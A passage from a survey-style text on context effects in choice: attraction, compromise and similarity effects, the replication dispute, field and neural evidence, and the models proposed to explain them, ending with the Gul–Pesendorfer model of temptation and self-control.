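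Sen's dinner guest has a sensible preference that violates the axiom even under the two-step procedure, though the reader who suggested the procedure could not think of one. She can see both apples from the start and knows everything about them, but if her neighbour takes one, she will still leave the other. The newspaper reader may likewise have known every paper for years before the ban. Showing people all the options in advance removes the menu effects that come from learning, but these two people's choices satisfy the axiom only if "the last apple" and "the only legal newspaper" count as separate options.

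## Attraction, compromise and similarity effects

The diner who heard about the frog's legs learned something about the kitchen, and the guest who left the last apple was being polite. Researchers have also found menu effects that neither information nor manners obviously explains, for instance when a student chooses between two brands of beer knowing only their prices and their scores in a blind tasting. Three such effects, similarity, compromise and attraction, have become the standard evidence that people violate IIA.

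### One pair of options and three additions

Each option has a score on two attributes, such as size and location for flats, and higher scores are better. Option A scores (6, 4) and option B scores (4, 6). When these are the only two options, half of people choose each. Adding any one of the three options below can shift choices towards B. The percentages are invented to illustrate each effect.

| Option added | Effect | A | B | Added option | B to A |
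|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% | – | 1 to 1 |
| (6.1, 3.9), a near-copy of A | Similarity | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2 to 1 |
| (2, 8), which puts B in the middle | Compromise | 30% | 45% | 25% | 1.5 to 1 |
| D = (3, 5), worse than B on both attributes | Attraction | 40% | 58% | 2% | 1.45 to 1 |

Each addition raises the odds of B against A, so all three effects violate the constant-ratio rule. B's own share rises only in the last row, so only that effect also violates regularity.

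In the similarity effect, as in the red bus example, the near-copy takes its share from A, so fixed rankings or a nested logit model can explain the effect.

The compromise effect is harder to reconcile with fixed rankings. In the table, the new option, (2, 8), takes 20 points from A and only 5 from B. Anyone with a fixed ranking who picks A from the pair and (2, 8) from the three must rank B, the middle option, last. But someone who multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results would never rank B last on its own, because B's scores lie exactly halfway between those of A and (2, 8). If everyone chose this way, (2, 8) would take share only from B. The compromise effect can also break regularity, but only if the shift is large. Once the new option has taken 25%, B needs more than two thirds of the remaining choices to exceed its original 50%.

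The attraction effect requires a much smaller shift to break regularity. B dominates D, meaning it is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one, but A doesn't dominate D because D scores higher on the second attribute. Hardly anyone chooses D. If its share is 2%, B needs only about 51% of the remaining choices to keep its 50%, and any more than that breaks regularity.

This is why attraction is the strongest evidence against standard models. No mixture of fixed rankings can violate regularity, so attraction is evidence against every model in which people draw a ranking, however they draw it, and then follow it. These models include the nested logit.

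### The founding experiments

Amos Tversky reported the similarity effect in 1972, in the article that introduced his elimination-by-aspects model. In that model, people discard options one attribute at a time. A small group of people chose repeatedly among gambles, among college applicants and among squares filled with dots. With gambles and applicants, a new option drew more choices away from the option it resembled than the constant-ratio rule allows. When people had to pick the square with the most dots, their choices fit the rule well.

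Luce wrote in 1977 that no experiment had yet refuted regularity. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) then reported the first systematic violations in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to make choices in six categories (cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets), where each option had two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. To help the cheap beer, the experimenters added a decoy at the same price with a rating of 40. They gave another group a decoy that the expensive beer dominated, to help that beer instead.

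In 18 of 24 comparisons between groups, the target (the option that the decoy should help) had a larger share when a decoy was present. The gain averaged 9.2 percentage points, with gains ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys.

The decoy's position mattered a lot. Decoys that matched the target on its strong attribute and were worse on its weak one, like the beer with a rating of 40, added 13 points on average. Lowering the rating to 30 added nothing more. Decoys that were worse only on the target's strong attribute, such as a $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, added 4 points, which could have been due to chance.

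Huber and colleagues noticed that if nobody ever takes the decoy, any shift between the other two options breaks regularity, because one of them has to gain. A violation in an arbitrary direction would therefore have meant little. But they had predicted which option would gain, and the similarity effect implied the opposite, since the decoy usually resembles the target more than the competitor. They also explained that earlier experimenters had missed the attraction effect because they had added options that people wanted, and the share that such an option takes can hide its effect on the choice between the others.

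Even choices between pairs are a problem for the logit model when one option dominates another. If everyone prefers B to D, the gap between their utilities must be infinite. But some people choose A over B and others choose B over A, so the gap between A and B is finite. The gap between A and D is also finite, and two finite gaps cannot add up to an infinite one. Luce had excluded dominated options from his theory.

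Itamar Simonson added the compromise effect in 1989, showing that a brand tends to gain share when the other options put it in the middle. The best-known results come from a camera experiment that he and Tversky published in 1992. People split equally between a cheap Minolta and a mid-priced one. When another group could also choose a much more expensive model, 57% took the mid-priced camera and the rest split about evenly between the other two. Among people who chose one of the original two cameras, the share taking the mid-priced one thus rose from half to more than 70%, a clear violation of the constant-ratio rule. Its share of all choices rose by only 7 points, which is weak evidence against regularity with about a hundred people in each group.

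### The replication dispute

The attraction effect gained a reputation for being widespread. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments that found it in consumer choice, gambling and judgements of size, and in children, monkeys, cats, hummingbirds, frogs, honeybees and slime moulds.

In 2014 two papers in the *Journal of Marketing Research* challenged that reputation. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that the effect depends on describing products with numbers, as most successful experiments had done. They found no effect when people chose between pictures of an apple and an orange, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. They also found none when people chose between milk and Tropicana orange juice, with a supermarket's own juice as the decoy, or when people tasted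 drinks. Earlier researchers had reported the effect with physical objects and with rectangles, but they failed to reproduce those results with picnickers. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn independently tried pictures and verbal descriptions, including Coca-Cola against Sprite with a little-known brand as the decoy, and found no effect. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett also found none in 2021 when people chose among films by title.

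Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires a chooser who is close to indifferent between the target and the competitor and who cares about both attributes to a similar degree. The chooser must also easily see that the target dominates the decoy, and the decoy must not be too unappealing. In a separate reply, Simonson called the replications misguided because they did not account for the process that produces the effect.

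The conditions are plausible. Someone who dislikes oranges will take the apple whatever else is on offer, and someone who likes supermarket juice may not see that Tropicana dominates it. Regularity is supposed to hold for every menu, so violations on some menus still refute it. But accepting the conditions means accepting much of what the critics said about shops, where people often have firm favourites and may not notice which products dominate which. It is also easy to blame an unmet condition after an experiment fails to find the effect, so a fair test has to check the conditions in advance.

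Hasan and colleagues ran the largest recent test as a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data. They recruited 2,293 online participants, of whom 1,996 saw menus with a decoy. Each made 12 choices covering six kinds of product: paper towels, highlighters, walking shoes, apartments, cars and laptops. The experimenters showed the attributes as numbers or bar graphs, arranged the products in rows or columns, and used all six orders of target, competitor and decoy, for a total of 24 conditions.

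The measure was the target's share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. Each product served as the target in turn, so differences in general popularity cancel out, and the share would be 50% if the decoy had no effect. The share was significantly above 50% in 23 of the 24 conditions and often around 60%. In the remaining condition it was 54.4%, which missed the study's strict threshold for significance. The effect was weaker with graphs than with numbers, and weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy.

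A 60% share on this measure probably means that regularity failed too. When planning the study, the researchers expected decoys to take 5% to 10% of choices. If the decoy took 10%, the target would still have 54% of all choices. A target with 54.4% on this measure would then have only 49% of all choices, so regularity might hold in that condition.

The experiment refutes the claim that the attraction effect requires numerical attributes, but the objection about real products remains, because a bar graph still reduces a laptop to two easily compared quantities. The choice of products also affected the results. Hasan and colleagues took the highlighters and paper towels from an earlier experiment because they had produced strong effects there. Analysed alone, those two products gave significant results in 20 of the 24 conditions. The apartments, cars and laptops, which had new attribute values,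 did so in only 11, although they supplied more data.

Schwartzstein (2025), in *Discussion of “Leveraging Cognitive-inspired Machine Learning to Understand Multi-attribute Preference Construction”*, comments on a study in which models that ignored the rest of the menu predicted naturalistic choices as well as models that took it into account. He offers several possible reasons why this differs from laboratory findings. Experimenters may present options artificially, use low stakes, control what people think about or build unusual menus. He suggests using the new methods to look for natural menus where theories predict an effect. If few everyday menus contain a well-placed decoy, a model without menu effects will predict well on average and still fail on those few.

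### Decoys that backfire

Some experimenters have found the opposite of the attraction effect, which they call the repulsion effect. In the example, adding D would move people from B to A. If hardly anyone took D, A's share would rise, which breaks regularity just as attraction does.

The clearest cases come from tasks where people judge which of three rectangles has the largest area, with height and width as the attributes. According to *Pair-wise comparison difficulty mediates the attraction effect*, the same rectangles produced attraction when Trueblood and colleagues (2013) set them in a row and repulsion when Spektor and colleagues (2018) set them in a triangle. The paper proposes that the triangle makes it harder to compare the target with the decoy, so people may not see that the target dominates the decoy.

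Menu effects can also depend on the order of the options within a single experiment. Hasan and colleagues summarise data from rectangles shown in a row, where three of the six left-to-right orders produced strong attraction, two strong repulsion and one little or no effect. The average across the orders was a small attraction effect. A small or zero average may therefore hide large menu effects that cancel out, just as the apple and blueberry totals stayed the same while every diner switched.

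Recent perceptual experiments have not settled the matter. *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice* adapted a rhesus macaque task for 50 human participants, who completed 400 trials each, and found no reliable decoy effect despite a preregistered prediction of one. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes attraction as robust in choices about value but inconsistent in perceptual ones. Repulsion also occurs in choices that don't involve shapes. Liu and Trueblood (2023) asked people to choose between tasks that differed in difficulty and length, both stated in numbers, and found weak repulsion in every format they tried. Correcting a data set for decoys requires knowing the direction of the effect, which so far depends on details such as where the options appear on the page.

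### Menus and purchases outside the laboratory

*The compromise effect in action* (2016) uses field data from a specialities restaurant, where customers ordered food they would eat and pay for. Most earlier evidence came from hypothetical choices. The study reports a compromise effect despite conditions that should weaken it, including a very large menu.

The most extensive field evidence on attraction comes from wine purchases. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain between August and October 2019. They compared wines on price and on average rating on Vivino, a wine-rating app. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which customers bought both wines about equally often, but one was cheaper and the other had a better rating.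 They then tested whether customers favoured whichever wine dominated the average of the other wines in the shop that day.

Customers were one or two percentage points more likely to choose a wine when it dominated others on offer. The effect grew with the proportion of other wines it dominated. It nearly disappeared among customers who bought wine often, perhaps because they already knew which bottles they liked.

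These results are suggestive, but the study tests less than the beer experiment did. Devine and colleagues did not know what was on the shelves, so they inferred each menu from what people bought in the same shop on the same day. These menus therefore omit any wine that nobody bought, which would be the purest decoy. Their measure also counts only purchases of the two target wines, so it provides evidence about the constant-ratio rule but cannot show that regularity failed. The regression controls for the number of wines, their prices and ratings, and the day of the week, but customers were not randomly assigned to shops, so shops with different selections may also have customers with different tastes.

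### Changes within one person

Most of this evidence concerns the share of a group that chooses each option. Suppose B's share is 50% in a group choosing between A and B, and 59% in a comparable group choosing from a larger menu. At least nine in every hundred people in the second group must have chosen B when they would have chosen A from the pair. We can't identify them from the shares, and the larger menu may have changed many more people's choices in both directions.

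Huber and colleagues looked for the switches directly. Two weeks after the first session, 93 of their students chose again from the same sets, with the decoys removed. The table gives the counts for their 552 pairs of answers.

| | Chose target with decoy present | Chose competitor with decoy present | Chose decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose target without decoy | 242 | 40 | 8 |
| Chose competitor without decoy | 69 | 190 | 3 |

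The students switched between target and competitor 109 times. If their answers express definite preferences, each switch violates contraction consistency. In 40 cases, the student chose the competitor when the decoy was there and the target when it wasn't, which the decoy can't explain. People often answer the same question differently two weeks apart. If ordinary inconsistency produced about 40 switches in each direction, the decoy accounts for the other 29, or about 5% of the pairs. Some students may have remembered their first answers and repeated them, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

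To separate a person's menu effect from her ordinary inconsistency, an experimenter needs to observe many of her choices. *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions* reports an experiment in which 16 people chose repeatedly among gambles. With decoys present, they took the target 57.3% of the time and the competitor 40.8%. The effect, measured as the target's share minus 50%, ranged from −7 to +22 points across individuals. Some of that spread must be chance, but the average of 7 points is evidently a poor predictor of any one person's effect.

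In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) had 233 people play an online property game and analysed the 189 who were clearly not answering at random. Each player first guessed the monthly rent of 500 homes from photographs, and these guesses were used as that player's measure of quality. Players then ranked the three homes on each menu, shown with new rents, by value for money, and were paid for answers that agreed with their earlier guesses. Two of the homes served as A and B. One was modest and cheap, the other was better and more expensive, and the player's guesses implied that they were equally good value. The third could come from anywhere on a ten-by-ten grid of quality and rent, so every player met good, bad and extreme alternatives many times. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues later fitted preference-learning models to these data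 in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. They chose the dataset partly because it allows inferences about individuals.

Rankings make this a stricter test than single choices would, because they show how a player orders A and B even when she puts the third home first. If her tastes vary from one menu to the next, as the commuter's did from morning to morning, but do not depend on the third home, she will rank A above B equally often whatever the third home is. So if that frequency depends on where the third home lies on the grid, no mixture of fixed rankings can explain it. Differences between players can't explain it either, since each player saw homes from the whole grid.

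How often players ranked A above B depended on the third home. Players favoured the better, more expensive home about 70% of the time overall, despite the matching. Attraction and compromise effects both appeared on top of that bias, and each shifted the ranking of A against B by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. A third home that was better than A on both attributes also moved players away from A. Dumbalska and colleagues call this "repulsion", a term also used for the different case in which a dominated decoy backfires.

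They found no similarity effect on average. This may be partly because they used rankings. When a near-copy of A is added, A loses first choices to it, but a player who ranks the copy first and A second still ranks A above B. Comparing the ranks of A and B therefore doesn't detect the substitution that drives the red bus example.

Players who showed a strong attraction effect tended to show a strong compromise effect too, with a correlation of 0.72. Players with stronger attraction or compromise effects also tended to show a weaker or reversed similarity effect, with correlations of −0.46 for attraction and −0.59 for compromise. Random error alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the differences between players probably reflect something stable about how each of them compares options.

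## Explanations of context effects

If the players in the property game differ in some lasting way, they presumably differ in how they compare options. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have proposed many theories of that comparison, mostly to explain the context effects called attraction, compromise and similarity. The theories matter to anyone who wants to learn what people prefer, because a decoy might distort how someone sees two laptops that she would otherwise rank consistently, or it might give her useful evidence about them.

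### Values that depend on the rest of the menu

A person who simply adds the scores of A = (6, 4) and B = (4, 6) gets 10 for each, and the decoy D = (3, 5) changes neither total. To produce a menu effect, a theory has to let the other options change how much a score counts. Schwartzstein writes a whole group of economic models in one form:

U(x | S) = Σ wⱼ(x, S) · uⱼ(x), summing over the attributes j.

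Here uⱼ(x) is what option x is worth to the person on attribute j, and it is the same on every menu. The weight wⱼ(x, S) depends on the menu S. These models therefore assume a stable preference, and they differ in what changes the weights.

In range models, a given difference on an attribute counts for less when the options are more spread out on that attribute. A and B are two points apart on each attribute. Adding D stretches the range of the first attribute to three points but leaves the second at two. A's lead on the first attribute is then two thirds of the range, while B's lead on the second is the full range, which favors B. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, trace this effect to the limits of nerve cells, which can fire only between zero and a few hundred times a second. The cells must represent all the values present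 within those limits, so when the range of values is wider, the same difference in value produces a smaller difference in firing.

Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl's focusing model (2013) assumes the opposite, that people give an attribute more weight when the options differ more on it. Adding D then increases the weight on the first attribute, which favors A.

In the salience model of Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2013), people overweight whichever attribute of an option stands out most from the menu's average. The salience of a score a, given an average m, is |a − m|/(a + m). With D on the menu, the averages are 4.33 and 5. The saliences of A's scores are 0.16 and 0.11, and those of B's are 0.04 and 0.09. Each option's 6 is more salient than its 4, so both options benefit equally and remain tied. Landry and Webb (2019) find in *Pairwise Normalization* that the salience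 model predicts attraction for some sets of options and the reverse for others.

Normalisation models divide each score by a sum that includes other scores. In the simplest version, that sum is the menu's total for the attribute. A is then worth 6/13 + 4/15 = 0.73 and B is worth 4/13 + 6/15 = 0.71. B is worth less than A, whereas the attraction effect would make B more attractive. This happens because D scores higher on the second attribute than on the first, so it adds more to the total that divides B's best score.

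Landry and Webb instead compare the options two at a time:

V(x, S) = Σ xₙ/(xₙ + yₙ), summing over every attribute n and every other option y.

A and B each get exactly 1 from their comparison with each other. From the comparison with D, A gets 6/9 + 4/9 = 1.111 and B gets 4/7 + 6/11 = 1.117. The totals are 2.111 for A and 2.117 for B, so B's is slightly higher. The gap matters only to someone who is close to indifferent, which is one of the conditions Huber and colleagues set for the effect. Moving D down to (2, 5) triples the gap.

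*A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, a thesis version of the property-game study, uses another rule, which moves each score away from the menu's average. The person's response to a score follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at that average. The table applies all these rules to the decoy and to (2, 8), the extreme option that makes B a compromise.

| Rule | Adding (3, 5) favours | Adding (2, 8) favours |
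|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | neither | neither |
| Focusing (more weight on wider ranges) | A | neither |
| Salience | neither | neither |
| Division by the menu total | A | A |
| Range (less weight on wider ranges) | B | neither |
| S-shaped response around the average | B | neither |
| Pairwise normalisation | B | B |

The range rule favours the compromise if the extreme option is slightly worse overall, such as (2, 7). If the extreme option is (2, 8), which has the same total as A and B, only the pairwise rule produces both effects.

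In the pairwise model, even a menu of two options affects the options' values. Landry and Webb prove that a person choosing between two options with two attributes takes the one whose scores have the larger product. She would choose (6, 4) over (8, 2), though both add up to 10. With three attributes, her choices can form a cycle. The model predicts that she chooses (3, 2, 1) over (2, 1, 3), (2, 1, 3) over (1, 3, 2), and (1, 3, 2) over (3, 2, 1), because in each pair the chosen option is better on two of the three attributes. In 1954, Kenneth May reported this cycle in 17 of 62 people choosing among hypothetical spouses, and nobody showed the opposite cycle. So if the unadjusted scores are her stable preference, removing the decoy isn't enough to reveal it.

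Landry and Webb also consider a version that adds a constant σ to each denominator, which makes the comparisons less sensitive. In the example, A and B tie when σ is 1, and A wins when it is larger. A decoy close to the target can then help the competitor, as the similarity effect would suggest. Allowing both attraction and its reverse makes the model easier to fit to any result, but the constant also leads to a testable prediction. Scaling up all the scores makes σ matter less, so attraction should be stronger among more valuable options. Landry and Webb cite a 2013 experiment by Selin Malkoc and colleagues, who found a robust attraction effect among desirable options but not among undesirable ones.

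### Normalisation in the brain

Much of the appeal of these models comes from neuroscience. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, recorded neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex that signal the value of looking at a target, and found that their activity depended on the values of the other available targets. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in another region when monkeys chose freely between lotteries. The same model fitted badly when only one of the two options could yield a reward.

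Suppose the brain divides each option's overall value by the total for the menu, then adds a fixed amount of noise. Someone chooses from three snacks worth 10, 8 and 2 to her. The normalised values of the better two are 0.50 and 0.40. If the third snack is worth 6 instead, they fall to 0.42 and 0.33. Noise can more easily reverse this smaller gap, so she should choose the snack worth 8 over the one worth 10 more often, which violates the constant-ratio rule. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, report choices by monkeys and people that fit this prediction.

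In *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influence decisions with multiple alternatives*, Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) reported two preregistered experiments, one of them a direct replication, that failed to reproduce the effect. Eye-tracking showed that people looked more at a third option when it was valuable. An earlier paper from the same group, *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, argues that such options slow people down and attract some choices but leave the odds between the other two unchanged, which would satisfy the constant-ratio rule. In *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*, Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2020) disputed the conclusion Gluth, Kern and colleagues drew from their experiments.

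Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over different kinds of choice. According to *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, a valuable third option can raise or lower people's accuracy, depending on how hard it is to choose between the other two. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* adds causal evidence, because the harmful effect was disrupted by stimulating part of the parietal cortex, the lobe where Louie and colleagues recorded their monkeys' neurons.

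Researchers have also tested normalisation in people who learn values from experience. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* finds that division by the total describes such learning poorly. But *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* reports two experiments in 2025, with 30 and 68 people, in which participants gave lower estimates for both better options when the worst option was more valuable. Division by the total predicts both falls. A simple range rule predicts a fall only for the middle option, because it always puts the best option at the top of the scale.

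Even if the brain does divide whole values by their total, that cannot explain the attraction effect. Dividing every value by the same number shrinks the gaps but keeps the order, so it can make a person's choices less reliable without making B more attractive than A. An explanation has to involve the separate attributes, where D can affect A and B differently, and most of this evidence doesn't concern them.

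### Preferences that build up over time

Other theories describe the choice as a race between options. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published decision field theory in 1993, and in 2001 they and Robert Roe used it to explain all three context effects.

1. At each moment the person attends to one attribute, and her attention switches at random between them.
2. Each option gains its score on that attribute minus the menu's average. When she thinks about the first attribute, A gains 1.67, B loses 0.33 and D loses 1.33. When she thinks about the second, A loses 1, B gains 1 and D stays level.
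3. Each option keeps a running total of these gains and losses. The options also inhibit one another, so a fraction of each total is subtracted from the others. The fraction is larger for options that are more alike.
4. She chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold.

If she attends to both attributes equally, A and B each gain 0.33 per step on average and D loses 0.67. Without inhibition, A and B would win equally often. But D's total soon becomes negative, and B's total rises when a fraction of that negative number is subtracted from it. If the fraction is a tenth, a D total of −5 adds half a point to B at each step. A is less like D, so this effect raises A's total less, and B wins more often.

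The similarity effect arises because attention switches between attributes. When the person thinks about the first attribute, preferences for A and its near-copy rise together, so the two split the choices made at those moments, while B gets the choices made at other moments. In the compromise effect, the middle option and each extreme inhibit each other, but the extremes are too different to inhibit each other much. Whenever the middle option falls behind, preferences for both extremes rise, so the extremes split the choices made then.

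Stable preferences are easy to identify in this theory because the menu affects only the race, while the scores and the average attention each attribute gets never change. But if someone slightly prefers A, D can help B enough that she chooses B, which is a mistake by her own standards.

### Evidence from noisy comparisons

A decoy can also change the choice of someone who is making the best use of what she knows. De Peuter and colleagues set out a model of this kind that Andrew Howes and colleagues had proposed, before adapting it for machine learning. The person has a fixed utility function but can't tell exactly how much utility each option would give her. She has two kinds of evidence:

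- a rough estimate of each option's utility, equal to the true utility plus random error
- a ranking of each pair of options on each attribute, which records that one is higher or that the two are too close to call, and which is occasionally wrong.

She combines this evidence with what she knows about options of the kind, works out the expected utility of each, and takes the highest.

To show why D matters, this example leaves out the rough estimates. It assumes that utility is the sum of the scores, and that scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. With two options, she expects the higher score on an attribute to be 6.67 and the lower to be 3.33. A is higher on one attribute and B on the other, so she expects each to total 10. With three options, she expects the scores on each attribute to be 7.5, 5 and 2.5.

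| | First attribute | Second attribute | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | highest, 7.5 | lowest, 2.5 | 10 |
| B | middle, 5 | highest, 7.5 | 12.5 |
| D | lowest, 2.5 | middle, 5 | 7.5 |

B now looks better because it beats D on both attributes, while A beats D on only one. The rough estimates bring her closer to the true totals of 10, 10 and 8, but she should still use the rankings unless the estimates are exact. Her situation is similar to that of the bettor who learned from an unwanted third bet, except that she learns how good the options are for her.

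The same reasoning yields a compromise effect for gambles, whose value is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize. If both attributes run from 0 to 10, an option that ranks in the middle on both has an expected product of 5 × 5 = 25, while one that ranks highest on one and lowest on the other has an expected product of 7.5 × 2.5 = 18.75. If the attributes are added instead, both options have an expected total of 10, so ranking in the middle is no advantage.

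According to Landry and Webb, Paulo Natenzon's 2018 model also treats context effects as a result of learning. It assumes that similar options are easier to compare, so a person is more certain that B beats D than that A beats D.

These models justify the decoy's influence only if nobody added it to the menu for that purpose. When a menu arises by chance, an option that ranks first on one attribute and second on the other is usually better than one that ranks first on one and last on the other. If a retailer stocks D in order to sell B, B's ranks no longer indicate its quality, and a customer who relies on them will overestimate B.

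### Overlooking and eliminating options

All the theories so far assume that the person evaluates everything on the menu. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay assume instead that she has one fixed ranking but applies it only to the options she notices. Their only restriction on her attention is that removing an option she overlooks doesn't change what she notices.

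Someone who prefers B to A might choose A from {A, B} because she overlooks B, and choose B from {A, B, D} because D draws her attention to it. But someone who prefers A to B would make the same choices if she noticed both options in the pair and only B and D in the larger menu. Both people have stable preferences, but these two choices don't reveal whether the chooser prefers A or B.

Other people may notice every option but discard whole groups of them before choosing. *Categorize Then Choose* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) gives the example of a visitor to a new town with a long list of restaurants. She decides on Italian food, ignores the rest of the list and picks the best Italian restaurant. If she had seen only that restaurant and a Mexican one next door, she might have chosen the Mexican one.

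In their model, some groups of options eliminate other groups when both are on the menu, and the person then chooses the remaining option she likes best. A group comparison must involve at least three options in all, so nothing is eliminated from a pair, and a choice between two options always reveals her preference. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to D, and that B and D form a group, "strong on the second attribute", that eliminates A. She chooses A from {A, B} but B from {A, B, D}.

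Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model also removes options in stages, but as Soltani and colleagues note, it cannot explain attraction.

Manzini and Mariotti tested their model on choices among sequences of payments over time. Each participant chose twice from every menu that could be drawn from four sequences. This design allowed over 20,000 possible patterns of choice, compared with 64 if participants had chosen only between pairs. Most participants violated WARP. Manzini and Mariotti prove that someone who always picks one option can violate WARP in only two basic ways. Her choices between pairs can form a cycle, or she can reject from a larger menu an option that she chooses over each of the others in pairs. They found both violations, but the second, a menu effect, was much more common.

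The large majority still satisfied a weaker condition that characterises the model. If a person chooses x over y when only those two are available, and also chooses x from a larger menu that includes y, she doesn't choose y from any menu drawn from the larger one that still includes x. The model did better than ordinary preference maximisation even on a measure that penalises a theory for allowing more patterns of choice. That doesn't establish that people were sorting the payments into groups, because a different model allows exactly the same choices as the less restrictive version of Manzini and Mariotti's. In that model, proposed by Vadim Cherepanov, Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni, people choose the best option that they can justify to themselves.

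### Tests that separate the theories

Varying how long people deliberate is a good test of decision field theory. The theory predicts that the attraction and compromise effects grow with deliberation, because inhibition takes time to build up, and experimenters have found that both effects shrink under time pressure. Howes's model could imply the opposite, if hurrying makes people's estimates of utility rougher but leaves their rankings intact. People would then rely more on the rankings, and so on the decoy. The results count against that version of the model, though hurried people may misjudge the rankings too.

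Researchers have used eye-tracking to test whether people overlook options. Landry and Webb cite a 2014 study in which Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart found that people facing three options with two attributes usually look at every attribute of every option. They mostly compare two options at a time on one attribute, as the pairwise model assumes. Failure to notice an option is therefore unlikely to cause the attraction effect in the standard experiments, though it is a much more plausible cause when a customer faces a full shelf of wine.

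Another test is to vary the decoy's attributes. Soltani and colleagues first found, for each participant, a risky gamble that was as attractive as a 70% chance of $20. They showed both with a third gamble for eight seconds, removed one of the three and gave the participant two seconds to choose between the others. They analyzed the trials in which the third gamble was removed, so it could affect the choice but could not be chosen. When the third gamble was worse than one of the pair on both probability and payoff, participants chose that one more often. When it was better on both, they chose that one less often. Third gambles far from the pair had strong effects, and nearby ones had no detectable effect.

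This fits the range model, since a distant gamble stretches the range more. But the experiment tested only two distances, so the results can't show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only once the gamble is far enough away. A sudden effect is possible in Howes's model, because people in it treat scores as equal when they are too close to tell apart. In the beer experiment, making the decoy even worse didn't increase the effect, which fits a threshold better than steady growth.

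In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb compared the range and pairwise models directly. People varied more in their behaviour than expected. The pairwise model captured this variation better than the range model or a standard logit model, both in the researchers' experiment and in a more ordinary data set. It also predicted new choices better.

Two opposing decoys would also distinguish the pairwise model from Manzini and Mariotti's. Someone who leans slightly towards A might switch to B when D = (3, 5) joins the menu. If (5, 3), which A dominates, is then added, the two decoys cancel exactly in the pairwise model, so she goes back to A. Manzini and Mariotti's condition rules this out, because she chose A from the pair and from the largest menu but B from the one in between. Most of their participants never showed that pattern, but they chose among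 sequences of payments, which aren't the matched decoys required for this test.

Schwartzstein, in his comments on naturalistic choices, raises the possibility that people also use different processes for different displays. He adds a term to the weights for cues such as the description or the layout. If he is right, a theory could explain the attraction effect when options are shown as numbers in a table but fail when they are shown as photographs of fruit.

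The theories also disagree about which choice is the better guide to a person's preferences. Suppose someone takes A from {A, B} and B from {A, B, D}. If D distorted her view of the scores, or helped B in a race, the choice from the pair is the better guide. If D gave her evidence, the choice from the larger menu is better, because she knew more when she made it.

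## Temptation and the cost of self-control

Unlike a decoy, a tempting option can affect a person without changing how the other options compare, because she has to resist it. Suppose a dieter can have no cake, a small slice or a large slice. Each option has two utilities. Its commitment utility, u, is how good she judges it to be before temptation arises, say that morning. Its temptation utility, v, is how strongly it attracts her when the cake is in front of her.

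| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cake | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Small slice | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Large slice | 0 | 4 | 4 |

### Preferring a smaller menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, separate two decisions. In the morning she chooses a menu, for instance by booking a restaurant, and in the evening she chooses an option from it. Someone who never feels temptation judges a menu by its best option. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she is indifferent between A and the combined menu A ∪ B, because B contains nothing better than the best of A. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this condition with a weaker one, set betweenness:

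If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

In this section, ≽ ranks menus rather than individual options. If A ≽ B, adding the options in menu B to menu A may make the decision-maker worse off than with A alone, but never worse off than with B alone.

The condition follows from two assumptions. An option she doesn't choose can never benefit her, and only the most tempting option on the menu can harm her. Her choice from the combined menu is also in A or in B, where the temptation is no greater, so the combined menu can't be better than both. The most tempting option on the combined menu is also in A or in B. She could choose the same option from the combined menu as she would from that smaller menu, under the same temptation, so the combined menu can't be worse than both.

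Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may not work like this. It might build up with every extra option, so that a full dessert trolley is worse than any single cake on it, or the person might not know in advance what will tempt her. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, later challenged set betweenness because it rules out cases like these.

Gul and Pesendorfer add three standard conditions: the ranking of menus is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it satisfies a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. They prove that all four conditions hold if and only if the value of a menu is

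V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where x and y range over A.

If she chooses x, V(A) equals u(x) minus the difference max v(y) − v(x). That difference is the self-control cost, the utility she loses by not choosing the most tempting option on the menu.

| Menu | Her choice | Self-control cost | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| {none} | none | 0 | 10 |
| {small} | small | 0 | 7 |
| {none, small} | none | 2 | 8 |
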